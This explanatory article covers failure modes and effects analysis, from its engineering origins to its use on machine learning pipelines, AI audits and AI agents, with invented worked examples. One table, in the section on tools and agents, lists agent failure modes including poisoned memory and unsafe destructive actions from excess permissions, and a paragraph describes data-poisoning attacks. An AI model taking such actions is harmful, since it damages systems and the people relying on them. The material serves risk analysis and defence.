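# Failure modes and effects analysis for machine learning systems and AI audits

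## How a failure modes and effects analysis works, and what machine learning changes

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a procedure for working out, ideally before a product ships or a process starts, how it could fail and which failures to deal with first. A team fills in a worksheet with a row for each possible failure, recording what could go wrong, why, what would follow and what already guards against it. The team then scores each row to set priorities. Engineers developed the method for machinery. Researchers and some companies have since applied it to machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. SMACTR, a framework for auditing AI systems inside the organisations that build them, includes an FMEA. But Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) write in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that developers rarely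 apply FMEA, or other traditional safety analyses, to software that contains machine learning.

The US armed forces formalised FMEA in 1949, according to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025). NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966) covered hardware on the Apollo program, and the car industry adopted the method in the 1970s. Some histories credit Ford with inventing FMEA in 1977, but Ford and Toyota were both using it before then, according to *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024). Makers of medical devices, drugs, aircraft and industrial robots now use it too, as do hospitals. Suppliers of car parts can hardly avoid it, because industry standards require them and their customers to write technical risk analysis into their contracts, according to *Failure Mode and Effects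 Analysis* (VDA QMC, 2023), a white paper from the German car industry's quality centre.

### Filling in the worksheet

A team analysing a bearing in an engine's coolant pump begins by writing down the bearing's function, which is to hold the pump's shaft in line and let it turn freely. (This example is invented, and its ratings are only there to show the arithmetic.) The team should draw on several departments. The rest of the worksheet depends on this first entry, because a part fails when it doesn't perform its function. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) required contractors to define failure in terms of performance parameters and allowable limits "for each specified output". This is fairly easy for a bearing, because the drawing gives the permitted play and friction, and someone can check them with a gauge.

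The team next lists the failure modes, the specific ways the part can fail to do its job. One is that the bearing cracks, an example that *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (Shefa and Topcu, 2025) also uses. The team then looks one level down for causes and one level up for effects. In this case, the bearing cracks because the grease breaks down when hot and the metal runs dry. The shaft then seizes, the pump stops and the engine overheats. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) points out that cause, mode and effect are relative terms. A team analysing the whole engine would list "pump stops" as the failure mode and the cracked bearing as its cause.

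The team also records the existing controls. Some prevent the cause, such as a specification that calls for heat-resistant grease, and others catch the failure before it does harm, such as an endurance run on prototype pumps. With these controls in mind, the team gives three ratings from 1 to 10, where 10 is always the worst. Severity is how bad the effect is. A 10 can mean danger to a person without warning, and a 1 means an effect nobody notices. Occurrence is how often the failure arises. Detection is how likely the failure is to escape notice, so a high score means it is hard to detect. This last scale is counterintuitive, and Barsalou reverses it in one sentence of the description but uses it correctly in the examples.

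Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number, or RPN:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The RPN runs from 1 to 1,000. Suppose the team rates the cracked bearing at severity 8, occurrence 3 and detection 4, for an RPN of 96. The detection score is middling because the endurance run takes place at room temperature, where the grease holds up well. The team decides to repeat the run at full operating temperature, assigns someone to arrange it and sets a due date. Once the new test is in place, the team rates the row again.

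| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Controls | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing cracks | Grease breaks down when hot | Shaft seizes, pump stops, engine overheats | Grease specification; endurance run at room temperature | 8 | 3 | 4 | 96 |
| Bearing cracks | Grease breaks down when hot | Shaft seizes, pump stops, engine overheats | Grease specification; endurance run at operating temperature | 8 | 3 | 2 | 48 |

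The RPN has halved and the bearing is no better than it was. What has improved is the chance of finding the flaw before customers do. A tougher grease would have lowered the occurrence rating instead. Severity is the stubborn one, because no amount of prevention or testing makes an overheated engine less serious; only a different concept does that. Barsalou cites a university that ran an FMEA on new housing and rated "high renovation costs" at 7, 8 and 10, for an RPN of 560. The planners switched to interior rooms with layouts that were easy to change, and severity fell to 3. (The reported new RPN is 210. Since 3 × 8 × 10 is 240, either another rating moved as well or somebody slipped.)

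An FMEA can run to hundreds of rows, and teams usually start with the highest RPNs and work down until time or money runs out. The multiplication behind the RPN has known faults, and in 2019 AIAG, the American car industry body, and its German counterpart replaced the RPN in their joint handbook with a lookup table (AIAG, 2019). The team returns to the worksheet when the design changes or a customer complaint reveals something new.

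### Design FMEA and process FMEA

The bearing row belongs to a design FMEA, whose rows cover the parts of a product. The team first draws a diagram of the parts and how they connect. The rows of a process FMEA cover the steps of a process, and the team starts from a flow chart. On the assembly line for the same pump, the step "pack the bearing with grease" might have "too little grease" as a failure mode, a badly adjusted dispenser as the cause and a dry bearing as the effect, even though the pump's design is sound.

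Engineers normally do the design FMEA before the process FMEA. They use the design FMEA's results in the plan for validating the design and the process FMEA's results in the plan for controlling production, as SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2021) sets out.

### A machine learning system as the thing analysed

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that nobody sets by hand. A training algorithm adjusts them until the model's outputs fit a set of examples, called the training data. A pedestrian detector for a car might learn from a million camera frames in which people have marked every pedestrian. The developers then estimate its error rate by counting its mistakes on frames they held back from training, called the test data. Deployment means putting the model into use, here in cars on the road. The whole sequence,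 from requesting data to monitoring the deployed model, is called the machine learning pipeline. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) divides it into eleven steps.

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. If all the training frames were taken in summer, snow, heavy coats and low sun are new to the detector, and its error rate can rise without any change to the model.

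Someone starting an FMEA on such a system first has to decide what the rows are, which is "a non-trivial task" according to *Beyond the ML Model* (2023). The rows could follow the components (training data, model, user interface), the stages of development, or the people involved. Schmitt and colleagues chose the stages, treating the pipeline much as a car maker treats an assembly line. Their open-source process FMEA template is called ML FMEA.

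The nearly identical label "ML-FMEA" is also used for work that applies machine learning to predict FMEA ratings or failure risks for ordinary products. For example, *Risk assessment in machine learning enhanced failure mode and effects analysis* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses classifiers and past FMEA data to predict failure risk, with a submersible pump as the test case.

### Where the method comes under strain

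The first difficulty comes in the function column. "Detect pedestrians" is a valid entry, but it has no obvious counterpart to the limits given for the bearing's function, because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, studied how machine learning fits the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, and they suspect that some perception tasks are impossible to specify even in principle. Developers use training data in place of a specification, and the data are bound to be incomplete. Salay and colleagues do offer a partial specification, the rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which lets developers filter out some false alarms but doesn't help when the detector misses a pedestrian.

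Machine learning also changes the kind of failure an FMEA has to cover. A bearing fails when a sound part cracks, but a detector that misses someone in a dark coat at dusk may be running exactly as its developers built it. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues for this reason that FMEA should not be used for AI at all. In Khlaaf's view, hardware techniques rely on random failures of parts, for which engineers have measured rates such as the mean time between failures, while software failures are systematic, meaning that they come from flaws in the design and can be removed only by changing it.

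Khlaaf is right about the occurrence rating. No table gives failure rates for a pedestrian detector, and the rating has to reflect how often inputs that the model gets wrong occur on the road, which depends on the roads as well as the model. But the general conclusion seems too strong. Engineers have long used FMEA for failures that are not random. Barsalou's list of typical causes includes a circuit with too little space between two components, and the badly adjusted grease dispenser is also a systematic fault. The Department of Defense explicitly excluded software from its 1980 procedure, but IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), the current general standard, covers hardware, software and processes that include human action.

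An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose the detector misses 200 of the 10,000 pedestrians in the test data, an error rate of 2%. If 300 of the pedestrians use wheelchairs and account for 90 of the misses, the rate is 30% for wheelchair users and about 1.1% for everyone else. An occurrence rating based on the 2% figure describes neither group. Salay and colleagues warn that even a representative training set may contain too few of the cases that matter most for safety, because those cases are often rare. When they are also scarce in the test data, the problem is hard to detect.

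Finally, retraining changes the system being analysed. Salay and colleagues note that training can produce a different model even when the data stay the same, and that two models that behave alike can differ greatly inside, which makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. An engineer who changes the grease in a pump has a fair idea of which worksheet rows to review. After developers retrain a detector on another month of frames, it may be better at detecting cyclists and worse at detecting people with umbrellas, but nobody can tell from the list of changes, so they have to run the tests again. An old worksheet therefore stays useful mainly where its ratings are based on repeatable tests.

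### The argument that failure analysis can stay as it is

Salay and colleagues saw most of these problems but still concluded that the failure analysis itself needed no change. They did find that about 40% of the 34 techniques in ISO 26262 for developing individual software units did not apply to machine learning at all. They also accepted that machine learning has faults of its own, in the structure of a network, the learning algorithm or the training set. But they argued that such a fault can only raise the error rate of the deployed component, and that every error is the same kind of event, an incorrect output for some input. Most failures of ordinary software take that form too, so they concluded that the existing guidance on failure analysis applies and the standard needs only to add a requirement for tools that find the new kinds of fault.

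If the detector wrongly reports a clear road, the effect on the brakes and on the person in front of the car is the same whether the cause is a coding error or a gap in the training data. A team can therefore trace the effects upward and rate their severity just as it did for the bearing. Similarly, in medicine, *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) works through a simplified clinical process, such as one where a model looks for lesions in a cancer patient's scan, and finds that the model fits into the FMEA "very smoothly". However, it adds that a team that knows nothing about the model's robustness has to assume that the model is unreliable.

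The problem is in the other columns. A single row for "incorrect output for some input" covers every mistake the detector could make. People in wheelchairs and people half hidden behind a van would get different occurrence ratings, and a test that exposes one weakness can easily miss the other. The fix also depends on the cause. If the training data includes too few wheelchair users, the team needs more data, but if a batch of frames was badly marked, somebody needs to mark them again. Until the team splits the row up, it can't give a sensible occurrence or detection rating or assign a fix. Salay and colleagues do take causes seriously, which is why they include fault-finding tools, but they keep causes separate from the list of failure modes, and for a learned component much of the work is in making that list.

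Standards writers have since examined causes in more detail. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems. It deals separately with "functional insufficiencies", roughly the cases in which a system works as built but is still not good enough, and proposes a causal model for them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes attention as having moved from the implementation to the data and tooling. Schmitt and colleagues complain that standards in this area require rigour across the whole pipeline without prescribing techniques to achieve it. They described the ISO document as emerging, and the published version has a section on safety analysis techniques, so the complaint may be slightly out of date.

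## Listing the ways a machine learning system can fail

A row in the pedestrian detector's worksheet could describe a fault in the pipeline (the training frames show too few cyclists), a wrong output (the detector mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post) or a failure of the whole car in use (the car doesn't brake for someone on a crossing). Giving each part of the model its own row is harder than it would be for a pump, whose drawing shows separate parts. A research scientist interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) said that the functions of a large model have no clear boundaries.

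The team usually knows who can fix the problem in a pipeline row. If the frames show too few cyclists, for example, the people who request data can ask for more. The team can also write the row before there is a model to test. But the row doesn't show how much the fault matters, because models differ in how well they handle a category with few examples.

For a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, a team can list the possible output errors mechanically. With n categories there are n(n − 1) ways to mistake one for another, so a model with five categories gives 20 rows. Salay, Angus and Czarnecki devised a version of FMEA for classifiers, called CFMEA, in *A Safety Analysis Method for Perceptual Components in Automated Driving* (2019), and tried it on a driving case study. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes CFMEA as a way to identify failure modes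 and risk levels in a driving system's perception models. Two of the three researchers had argued in 2017 that failure analysis needed no change for machine learning, so they evidently came to see a use for a more specific method. Output rows are easy to connect to harm, since mistaking a pedestrian for empty road is worse than mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian. But they don't identify the cause of an error, and they leave out correct answers that arrive too late.

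Rows for the system in use can include failures that occur even when the model works correctly. In *Beyond the ML Model*, a case study of software that generates images from text, one failure mode is that an artist can't enter prompts in their native language. But such a row may give little idea of who should fix what.

A team can combine these levels. In *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, Torc's transcript of a 2025 presentation by Schmitt and three co-authors, Schmitt explains that severity ratings come from the system-level FMEA and occurrence ratings come from the levels below it. A team with only pipeline rows would have to guess at severity.

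### The ML FMEA template

The rows in ML FMEA are steps in the machine learning pipeline. Schmitt and colleagues describe three to six potential failures for each of the eleven steps and match them with practices that machine learning engineers already know. The table gives one failure for each step.

| Pipeline step | Example of a failure | Matching practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The request omits data that the model needs | Define the problem clearly |
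| 2. Collect data | The data don't match the intent of the request | Automate collection and monitor it |
| 3. Ingest data | A security breach exposes sensitive data | Encryption, access controls, audit logs |
| 4. Validate data | Corrupt data go into training | Automatic checks of structure and data type |
| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias | Standard cleaning procedures |
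| 6. Train model | The model fits its examples too closely or too loosely | Tests on different subsets of the data |
| 7. Tune model | Redundant inputs reduce accuracy | Remove inputs that add little |
| 8. Analyse model | A single metric gives an incomplete picture | Use several metrics |
| 9. Deploy model | The team can't undo a bad release | Rollback to a known release |
| 10. Validate model | The test data derive from the training data | Collect an independent data set |
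| 11. Analyse model feedback | Performance drifts and nobody notices | Drift monitoring, safety indicators |

Validation comes after deployment. Schmitt explained at the event that deployment here means moving the model from the cloud to the vehicle's own processor, which has less memory and computing power. The team may have to reshape the model to fit, so it checks the performance again before release.

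Most of the worksheet's columns are the same as in any process FMEA, including the three ratings and the RPN. Schmitt and colleagues changed four. The process step became a pipeline step, the failure mode became that of "the ML model of interest", the causes became pipeline causes, and the current controls became pipeline best practices or process controls. They also filled in these four columns in advance, which probably helps a team more than the new names do. (A table in the paper says the cause column corresponds to the *effects* column of an ordinary process FMEA. This looks like a slip, because the template has a separate column for effects.)

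Another column holds guide words, which prompt analysts to think of ways a step can go wrong. For example, in the "preprocess data" step, the guide word "missing" leads to the failure mode "insufficient data processing". The cause is poor handling of missing values, which can bias the model, and the control is a standard procedure for cleaning data. For the pedestrian detector, a script might delete every frame with a gap in its distance readings. If most gaps come from heavy rain, the script removes most of the rain from the training data. A standard procedure would at least require someone to decide what to do with those frames.

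The next two rows are less convincing. The guide words "incorrect" and "too little" both lead to "insufficient data preprocessing", which is almost the same failure mode again. Under "too little", the cause is inadequate feature engineering, meaning a poor choice of which model inputs to compute from the raw data. The control is to document the transformations. Documentation helps a team trace a fault later, but it doesn't improve the choice of inputs. A team using the template should check that each control would prevent or reveal the cause next to it.

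### Why analyse the process?

Schmitt and colleagues analyse the pipeline because the model is opaque. They treat the model as the pipeline's output, and Schmitt said at the event that "if we have a quality process we'll have a quality model". Pennar, who also presented, said that an analyst who traces a driving failure to the perception model may simply recommend better training data, when the real problem is a systematic annotation error that a step-by-step review of the pipeline could uncover.

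Schmitt's summary is too optimistic if taken literally. Nobody can fully specify what a good detector is, so a team could carry out all eleven steps competently and still produce a model that misses people at dusk. The presenters said that ML FMEA is not a standalone tool and doesn't replace a hazard and risk analysis.

Schmitt and colleagues also wanted to supply the specific technique that they think the standards lack. They say that ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, lists FMEA "at the process level" as one method and recommends it for offline training, but gives little guidance on how to do it. They also say that ISO/PAS 8800, the road vehicle document on AI, calls for analyses to ensure that developers apply engineering rigour and best practices to the pipeline. An ML FMEA could serve as evidence for that, but so could other kinds of analysis.

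### The 2026 additions

The 2025 pipeline had no step for labelling, even though a detector learns from labels. In *The ML FMEA in Action*, Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026) add a "Step 5" for constructing ground truth or reward signals. Ground truth is the answers taken as correct during training, such as the boxes that people draw around pedestrians. A reward signal is a score for a system that learns by trial and error, and a badly chosen one can teach a robot the wrong behaviour. They also add a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses hazards at the level of the whole system. This makes the hazard analysis that the presenters had insisted on part of the pipeline.

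In the 2025 paper, Schmitt and colleagues left a proof of concept to future work. At the event, Schmitt called the paper "really conceptual" but mentioned that Torc had spent several months applying the method to a model. The 2026 paper illustrates the two new steps with applications to autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot. It also introduces rating criteria specific to machine learning and maps the worksheet to the requirements of several standards. Its abstract calls the method "proven", but the applications are evidence only that teams can use the worksheet on real systems. Showing a benefit would require comparing the failures found using the worksheet with those that a similar team found without it.

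### Two rows for the pedestrian detector

The following rows are invented, and the team has yet to rate them.

| Pipeline step | Guide word | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Current control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Too little | Too few night-time pedestrians in the training data | Collection cars drive mostly in office hours | Detector misses people in the dark; car brakes late or not at all | Count of frames by time of day |
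| Construct ground truth | Incorrect | Labels in a format that the training software misreads | Annotation firm and training software describe boxes differently | Detector learns the wrong size for pedestrians; car misjudges where they are | Automatic check that each box has four numbers |

Both controls are flawed. The team counts night-time frames when it should count the pedestrians in them, so a few nights of filming an empty motorway would make the total look adequate without adding any pedestrians.

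In the label row, suppose the annotation firm gives the left, top, right and bottom edges of each box in pixels, but the training software expects left, top, width and height. A box with the numbers 100, 200, 160 and 380 should be 60 pixels wide and 180 tall. The software makes it 160 wide and 380 tall, more than five times the correct area. Both formats use four numbers, so the box passes the automatic check. If the same firm labelled the test data, the test boxes have the same error and the detector can still score well. Anyone who drew a few of the boxes on their frames would see the mistake immediately.

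A team can check its rows against a published list of failures. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven kinds of attack and six unintended failures, such as testing under unrealistic conditions and an inability to handle tilted or noisy images. The list of attacks is especially useful because a prompt like "too little" is unlikely to make anyone think of sabotage. In one example, researchers corrupted 8% of the data for a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and the dose changed by about 75% for half the patients. Microsoft used the list to change its development process, and its engineers now have a threat model to work through before they deploy a machine learning system.

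### Tools, agents and organisations

That list predates today's AI agents, which use software tools, store information between tasks and act over many steps. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that covers these agents. It sorts failures into four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and the network or organisation around it. A failure can belong to more than one level. Four of its twelve failure modes follow.

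| Level | Failure mode | Typical causes | Warning signs | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Drift in the input data | New users, sensors or policies | Errors on a fixed set of check cases | Drift monitoring, targeted re-evaluation |
| Operational loop | Poisoned or outdated memory | Stored entries never expire, and nothing resolves conflicts | Reuse of stale information | Filters on new entries, expiry |
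| Loop and conduct | Unsafe actions | Excess permissions, mistaken target | Attempted destructive command | Minimal permissions, independent approval, rollback |
| Network and governance | Information loss between agents | Repeated summarising | Missing critical facts | Fewer hand-offs, excerpts from the sources |

The function column takes more thought to fill in for these systems than for a detector. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it is invalid. An agent that recognises it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the question to a person has succeeded.

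Failures can also have organisational causes, such as unclear rules for escalating a problem and people's tendency to trust automated output too readily. When several agents work together, they may also fail on the same cases. Suppose two agents each miss 10% of the errors in a document. If their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. If both agents run on the same model and tend to miss the same errors, the figure could be close to 10%, so the second agent would help very little.

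Their summary table has no ratings and no column for effects. A team would have to add both for its own system to turn the table into a finished worksheet. Outdated memory, for instance, might be a nuisance in a travel assistant but dangerous in one that gives maintenance instructions.

### Failures in the interactions

Pan and colleagues also describe a failure that is hard to capture in any list of parts. A maintenance assistant retrieves an obsolete procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component appears to have failed when examined on its own. Critics of FMEA object that a team working through parts or steps one at a time will miss harm caused by interactions between them.

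System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the losses the analysts want to prevent, whereas FMEA starts with failure modes. The analysts identify the system states, called hazards, that could lead to those losses. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including people and organisations, and the feedback each controller receives. For every control action, they ask how it could be unsafe if missing, wrong or badly timed. Finally, they work out scenarios that could cause each unsafe action. STPA has no equivalent of FMEA's occurrence rating.

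*Beyond the ML Model* compares FMEA and STPA in a text-to-image case study. Its lead author applied both methods to data processing, to the combination of the image model with its safety filters, and to a filmmaker's use of the product, spending 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses. The analyses drew on workshops with 15 artists, interviews with eight people who develop or evaluate such models, and published sources. The FMEAs produced 22, 14 and 11 failure modes, and the STPAs produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions, a total of 47 for each method.

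Both methods revealed that a filter meant to remove non-English text could also remove new English words. According to the study, such words often come from marginalised groups, so artists from those groups might find the tool less useful. Only STPA revealed that the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them to the product team too late. It also revealed that a feedback loop was missing, because the product team never saw the results from the filter that checks finished images.

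The equal totals are weak evidence about which method is better, because the same person led all the analyses and none was meant to be complete. The late requirements are also weaker evidence against FMEA than they look, because all six steps in the data-processing FMEA were filters, which left communication between teams outside its scope. ML FMEA does cover such delays, since the failures in its first step include late data requests. The missing feedback loop is better evidence for the objection, because a team that asks how each existing step could fail has no obvious reason to notice a connection that nobody built.

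Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners in 2022, who saw merit in both FMEA and STPA. The practitioners came from six companies, and all worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, mostly as researchers, advisers or managers. Only two were engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method with an example from outside machine learning (a car tyre for FMEA, a surgical technique for STPA) and about ten minutes discussing it. The interviewer also varied the order of the methods between interviews.

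The practitioners strongly agreed that either FMEA or STPA would bring useful structure to their work. They were good at naming failure modes, such as a chatbot that responds worse to people from poorer postcodes, but doubted that they could list them all. Several wanted FMEA to specify who suffers each effect, and many said that using it also required a deep understanding of the social setting. They liked that STPA starts with people and losses, though some worried that a control diagram would oversimplify social relationships. STPA also seemed harder to adopt, because it was less familiar and needed more coordination between teams. A product manager said both methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at".

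These first impressions come from practitioners without expertise in safety engineering, mostly at large companies and in North America. The practitioners knew the obstacles to adoption from experience, so their views are good evidence about those obstacles, but they are weak evidence about how many failures either method would find.

*Beyond the ML Model* recommends using both STPA and FMEA, starting with STPA, because it is often harder to change how the parts of a system interact than to change a single part. STPA needs people with a view of the whole system. People who know a particular step well can then do the FMEA for that step.

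## Rating severity, occurrence and detection

The two pedestrian-detector rows still need ratings, but engineers wrote most standard rating tables for manufactured parts. Schmitt and colleagues wrote their 2026 criteria for ML FMEA to resolve ambiguities in applying the traditional criteria to machine learning development.

Other scales come with anchors, which are descriptions of what the scores mean. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi) uses ten-point scales from a report on radiation therapy. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a four-point scale from an audit of a model that detects hip fractures. A draft handbook on machine learning from ECSS (2023), which writes standards for European space projects, also uses four points.

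| Scale | Severity | Occurrence | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical quality management, 1 to 10 | "No effect" to "catastrophic" | Under 0.01% to over 5% | Chance of going undetected from under 0.0001 to over 0.2 |
| Hip-fracture audit, 1 to 4 | No injury and no intervention needed, to possible injury or death and extreme loss of trust | At most once in six months, to several times a day | Not rated |
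| ECSS draft, 1 to 4 | Negligible to catastrophic | Probability of at most 0.00001, to over 0.1 | Not rated |

### Severity depends on the use

The severity of a wrong output depends on how the output is used. If a car's software reads a 60 km/h sign as 120, the car could speed dangerously. This example comes from *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025), which uses FMEA to rank misread signs across driving scenarios. If a road authority used the same model to inventory its signs, the same mistake might only mean that someone has to go and check the sign.

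The direction of an error can matter more than its size. The final version of the space handbook, ECSS (2024), discusses a model that estimates a lander's distance from the Moon's surface so that its boosters fire at the right time. If they fire too late, the lander crashes, which is probably a "critical" failure, the second-worst level. If they fire too early, the lander burns extra fuel, which is tolerable if it has enough in reserve. The analysis therefore needs separate rows for overestimating and underestimating the distance.

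(Raters should also check which way a scale runs. The ECSS draft numbers its severity levels from 1 for catastrophic to 4 for negligible, but later advises engineers to bring serious failures "down to a Severity level of 1". Taken literally, this would make them catastrophic.)

### Occurrence depends on the inputs

Quality Digest, a trade magazine, suggests basing occurrence on validation data, so a model with 94% accuracy has a failure rate of about 6%. The medical scale gives its maximum score of 10 to any failure rate of 5% or more, so it doesn't distinguish this model from one that is wrong half the time.

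The 6% figure also holds only if the inputs in use resemble the validation data. The figure is hard to check after deployment because, as Liu and colleagues point out, nobody routinely records the correct answer for each case. Auditors may have to rely on weaker evidence, such as user feedback and registers of adverse events.

The occurrence rating also depends on whether the team counts failures per input or over time. A pedestrian detector that processes 30 frames a second and fails on 0.01% of them is at the bottom of the medical scale. But it makes a mistake about every five and a half minutes, although most of these may be harmless because the next frame corrects them. The hip-fracture audit counted failures over time instead, but this makes the rating depend on the workload. A model that fails on 1% of scans fails about three times a day in a hospital with 300 scans a day, and about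 once in 100 days in a clinic with one scan a day.

Occurrence is also ambiguous for rows about the pipeline. For "too few night-time pedestrians in the training data", the team could rate how often data collection goes wrong in this way or how often a car meets a pedestrian in the dark. The two rates are closer on an assembly line, where a grease dispenser that fails once in a thousand times spoils one pump in a thousand. A gap in the training data affects every car that runs the model. Once the data exist, the team can check whether the gap is there, so the second rating is usually more useful.

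The ECSS draft sets the probability of a machine learning failure to 1 unless someone can prove a lower probability mathematically, so the occurrence score is nearly always 4. It cites guidance on medical device software that recommends a probability of 1 because there is no agreed way to estimate how likely a software failure is. The draft multiplies severity by occurrence and counts a result of 6 or more as critical. With that occurrence score, even a "major" failure, which has a severity score of 2, reaches 8, so every failure above "negligible" is critical. This is cautious, but it leaves only severity for setting priorities. The final version keeps the severity levels and drops the probability table and the criticality matrix.

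Another option is to start from a target failure rate. In Torc's transcript, Seifert gives the example, with admittedly made-up numbers, of a system that may fail at most ten times in a billion hours. The team would use that limit to work out how good a pipeline step, such as checking the training images, has to be. But the team would need to know how much each bad image raises the car's failure rate, which for a learned model it would probably have to find by experiment.

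### Rating each user group

In *FMEA-AI*, Li and Chignell (2022) extend FMEA to identify user groups explicitly when calculating the likelihood and severity of fairness failures. They contrast this with impact assessments that help regulators give a whole AI system a single risk level.

Li and Chignell define fairness as satisfying people's claims to a good in proportion to the strength of each claim. The detector described earlier missed 30% of wheelchair users and about 1.1% of other pedestrians. If everyone has an equally strong claim to be detected, these rates should be equal. (This comparison is not Li and Chignell's own.) With a separate row for each group, missed detections get an occurrence score of 10 on the medical scale for wheelchair users and a lower score for everyone else.

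A detector that missed 30% of all pedestrians would be fair by this definition, so a team needs a separate safety rating. FMEA-AI covers both fairness and safety risks. Li and Chignell call their definition objective, but someone still has to judge how strong each person's claim is. This is easy for pedestrians but much harder for loan applicants.

The probabilities can also be unreliable. A note in *FMEA-AI* suggests that formal verification and testing could establish likelihoods "with high certainty", which seems optimistic for small groups. If the test data contain ten wheelchair users and the detector misses three, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

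Severity can differ between groups too. *TAI-PRM*, a framework that applies FMEA to ethical risks, gives the example of an organisation with no policy for removing old records. An inappropriate disclosure could affect vulnerable people severely, while others might barely notice it.

### Detection depends on whether anyone notices

Mercolli and colleagues rated their simplified clinical process, in which physicians interpret the model's output, but warn that the numbers are not a reference for a real FMEA. The table shows all the failures in the model's part of the process and the three highest-scoring failures in the physicians' part. It omits the other four failures in the physicians' part, which score 20 or 40.

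| Failure mode | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data arrive damaged or not at all | Network failure | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Data arrive damaged or not at all | Data in the wrong format | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Model gives a wrong output | Hardware failure | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Model gives a wrong output | Non-robust model | 8 | 3 | 10 | 240 |
| Model gives a wrong output | Improper input | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
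| Physicians misread the data | Human error | 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 |
| Physicians misread the data | Wrong output from the model | 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 |
| Physicians choose the wrong treatment | Too little decision support | 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 |

A hardware failure is hard to miss, so it gets a detection score of 1. An improper input, such as a type of scan the model was not built for, gets a 3 because the output will probably look wrong. A non-robust model, one that can fail when the input changes slightly, gets a 10. It might miss a tumour, and the patient's treatment might then go ahead without an experienced specialist looking at the images. A model can do well in testing and still be non-robust. Mercolli and colleagues trained a model that outlined livers well in its test scans, then made its output much worse by adding noise that a person would hardly notice.

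These are first-pass ratings, deliberately made without considering existing checks. Mercolli and colleagues then draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. A wrong model output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also fail to notice the error. The team can therefore lower the detection score on a second pass. If it fell from 10 to 2, the RPN for the non-robust model would fall from 240 to 48.

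That reduction needs evidence. On this scale, a failure scores 10 if its chance of going undetected is above 0.2, so physician review doesn't lower the score if physicians miss more than one wrong output in five. Liu and colleagues list automation bias, or too much trust in a machine's output, among the causes of poor performance in use. They also expect models to make different mistakes from human experts, so a physician who is good at checking a colleague's work may not be as good at checking a model's. A team could measure how often physicians catch errors by mixing known ones into the cases they review.

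Some failures don't produce a wrong answer. A model might learn to diagnose skin cancer from the marks surgeons draw on the skin, and be right as long as the marks are there. Liu and colleagues count this as an error because it makes future mistakes likely, but checking only the model's answers won't reveal it.

The hip-fracture audit left out detection scores. Most of the risks were hard to detect in the clinical workflow, so their scores would have been nearly identical, and identical detection scores don't change the order of the RPNs. However, the omission can matter for risks that are easier to detect. Suppose one risk has severity 3 and occurrence 3, and another has severity 4 and occurrence 2. Without detection, the first ranks higher, by 9 to 8. If the first is easy to detect and has a detection score of 1, while the second has a score of 4, the second ranks higher, by 32 to 9.

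### Rating the two pedestrian-detector rows

These ratings are invented, like the rows themselves.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few night-time pedestrians in the training data | 10 | 4 | 7 | 280 |
| Labels in a format that the training software misreads | 5 | 8 | 8 | 320 |

The night-time failure can kill someone, so its severity is 10. Its occurrence is only 4 because street lamps light most of the pedestrians the cars encounter after dark. Its detection rating is 7 because night-time pedestrians are scarce in the test data too.

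The misread labels make boxes too large, so the car overestimates how much of the road pedestrians take up and brakes when it doesn't need to. The team considers this unpleasant and occasionally harmful, and rates its severity 5. Occurrence is 8 because the error affects most pedestrians, and detection is also 8 because the test labels contain the same error.

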